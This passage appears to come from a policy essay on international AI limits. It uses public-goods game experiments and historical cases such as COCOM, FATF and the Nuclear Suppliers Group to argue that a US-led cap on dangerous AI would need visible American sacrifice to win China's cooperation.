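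Enforcement raised privileged groups' combined earnings only slightly, from 99 to about 101 tokens a round. The strong player gained about 10 tokens a round while the other two players lost about 4 each, a pattern that resembles coercive hegemony.

Others also seem to cooperate more when the strong player gives something up. *Leading with(out) Sacrifice?* (Glöckner, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2009) compared two settings in which one team member had a stronger incentive to contribute than the rest. The others cooperated more when contributing was a sacrifice for that member than when it was the member's most profitable choice. However, setting an example may not be enough. Yu and Kocher (2020) studied groups of four in which two members benefited more from the shared project, but every member would still earn most by contributing nothing. Leading by example had only a small effect on contributions.

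Governments have more at stake than students playing for a few euros, and China has far more ways to retaliate than a player with 20 tokens. Still, the experiments help explain why American limits that did not apply to American companies might meet resistance even from countries they would make safer. Limits that required a visible sacrifice from the United States would have a better chance of attracting cooperation, though Glöckner and colleagues' result does not guarantee this.

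### Strong targets and costly restraint

The historical cases differ in how much the leader gave up and in whether the target could do it serious harm.

| | Target could do little harm | Target could do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader gave up little | South Korea and Taiwan dropped their nuclear programmes; most countries listed by FATF changed their laws | COCOM delayed the Soviet Union but did not cap its capabilities |
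| Leader gave up a lot | Portugal and Brazil gave in to Britain, after decades of effort | The United States resisted British searches from 1841 until 1862 |

For the United States, limiting AI worldwide would require large sacrifices and a confrontation with a rival that could seriously harm it. Britain's dispute with the United States is the only case here with both features, and Britain got its way after two decades only because American politics had changed. One dispute from the age of sail is weak evidence. The United States also has an advantage over China that Britain lacked, since it can withhold chips without boarding ships, but COCOM could withhold supplies too and only slowed the Soviet Union.

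The Nuclear Suppliers Group included the United States' strongest rival, the Soviet Union, which had good reason to join because the export rules restrained other countries without limiting its own arsenal. A cap on the most dangerous AI would have to restrain the United States and China themselves, so China would need a stronger reason to accept it.
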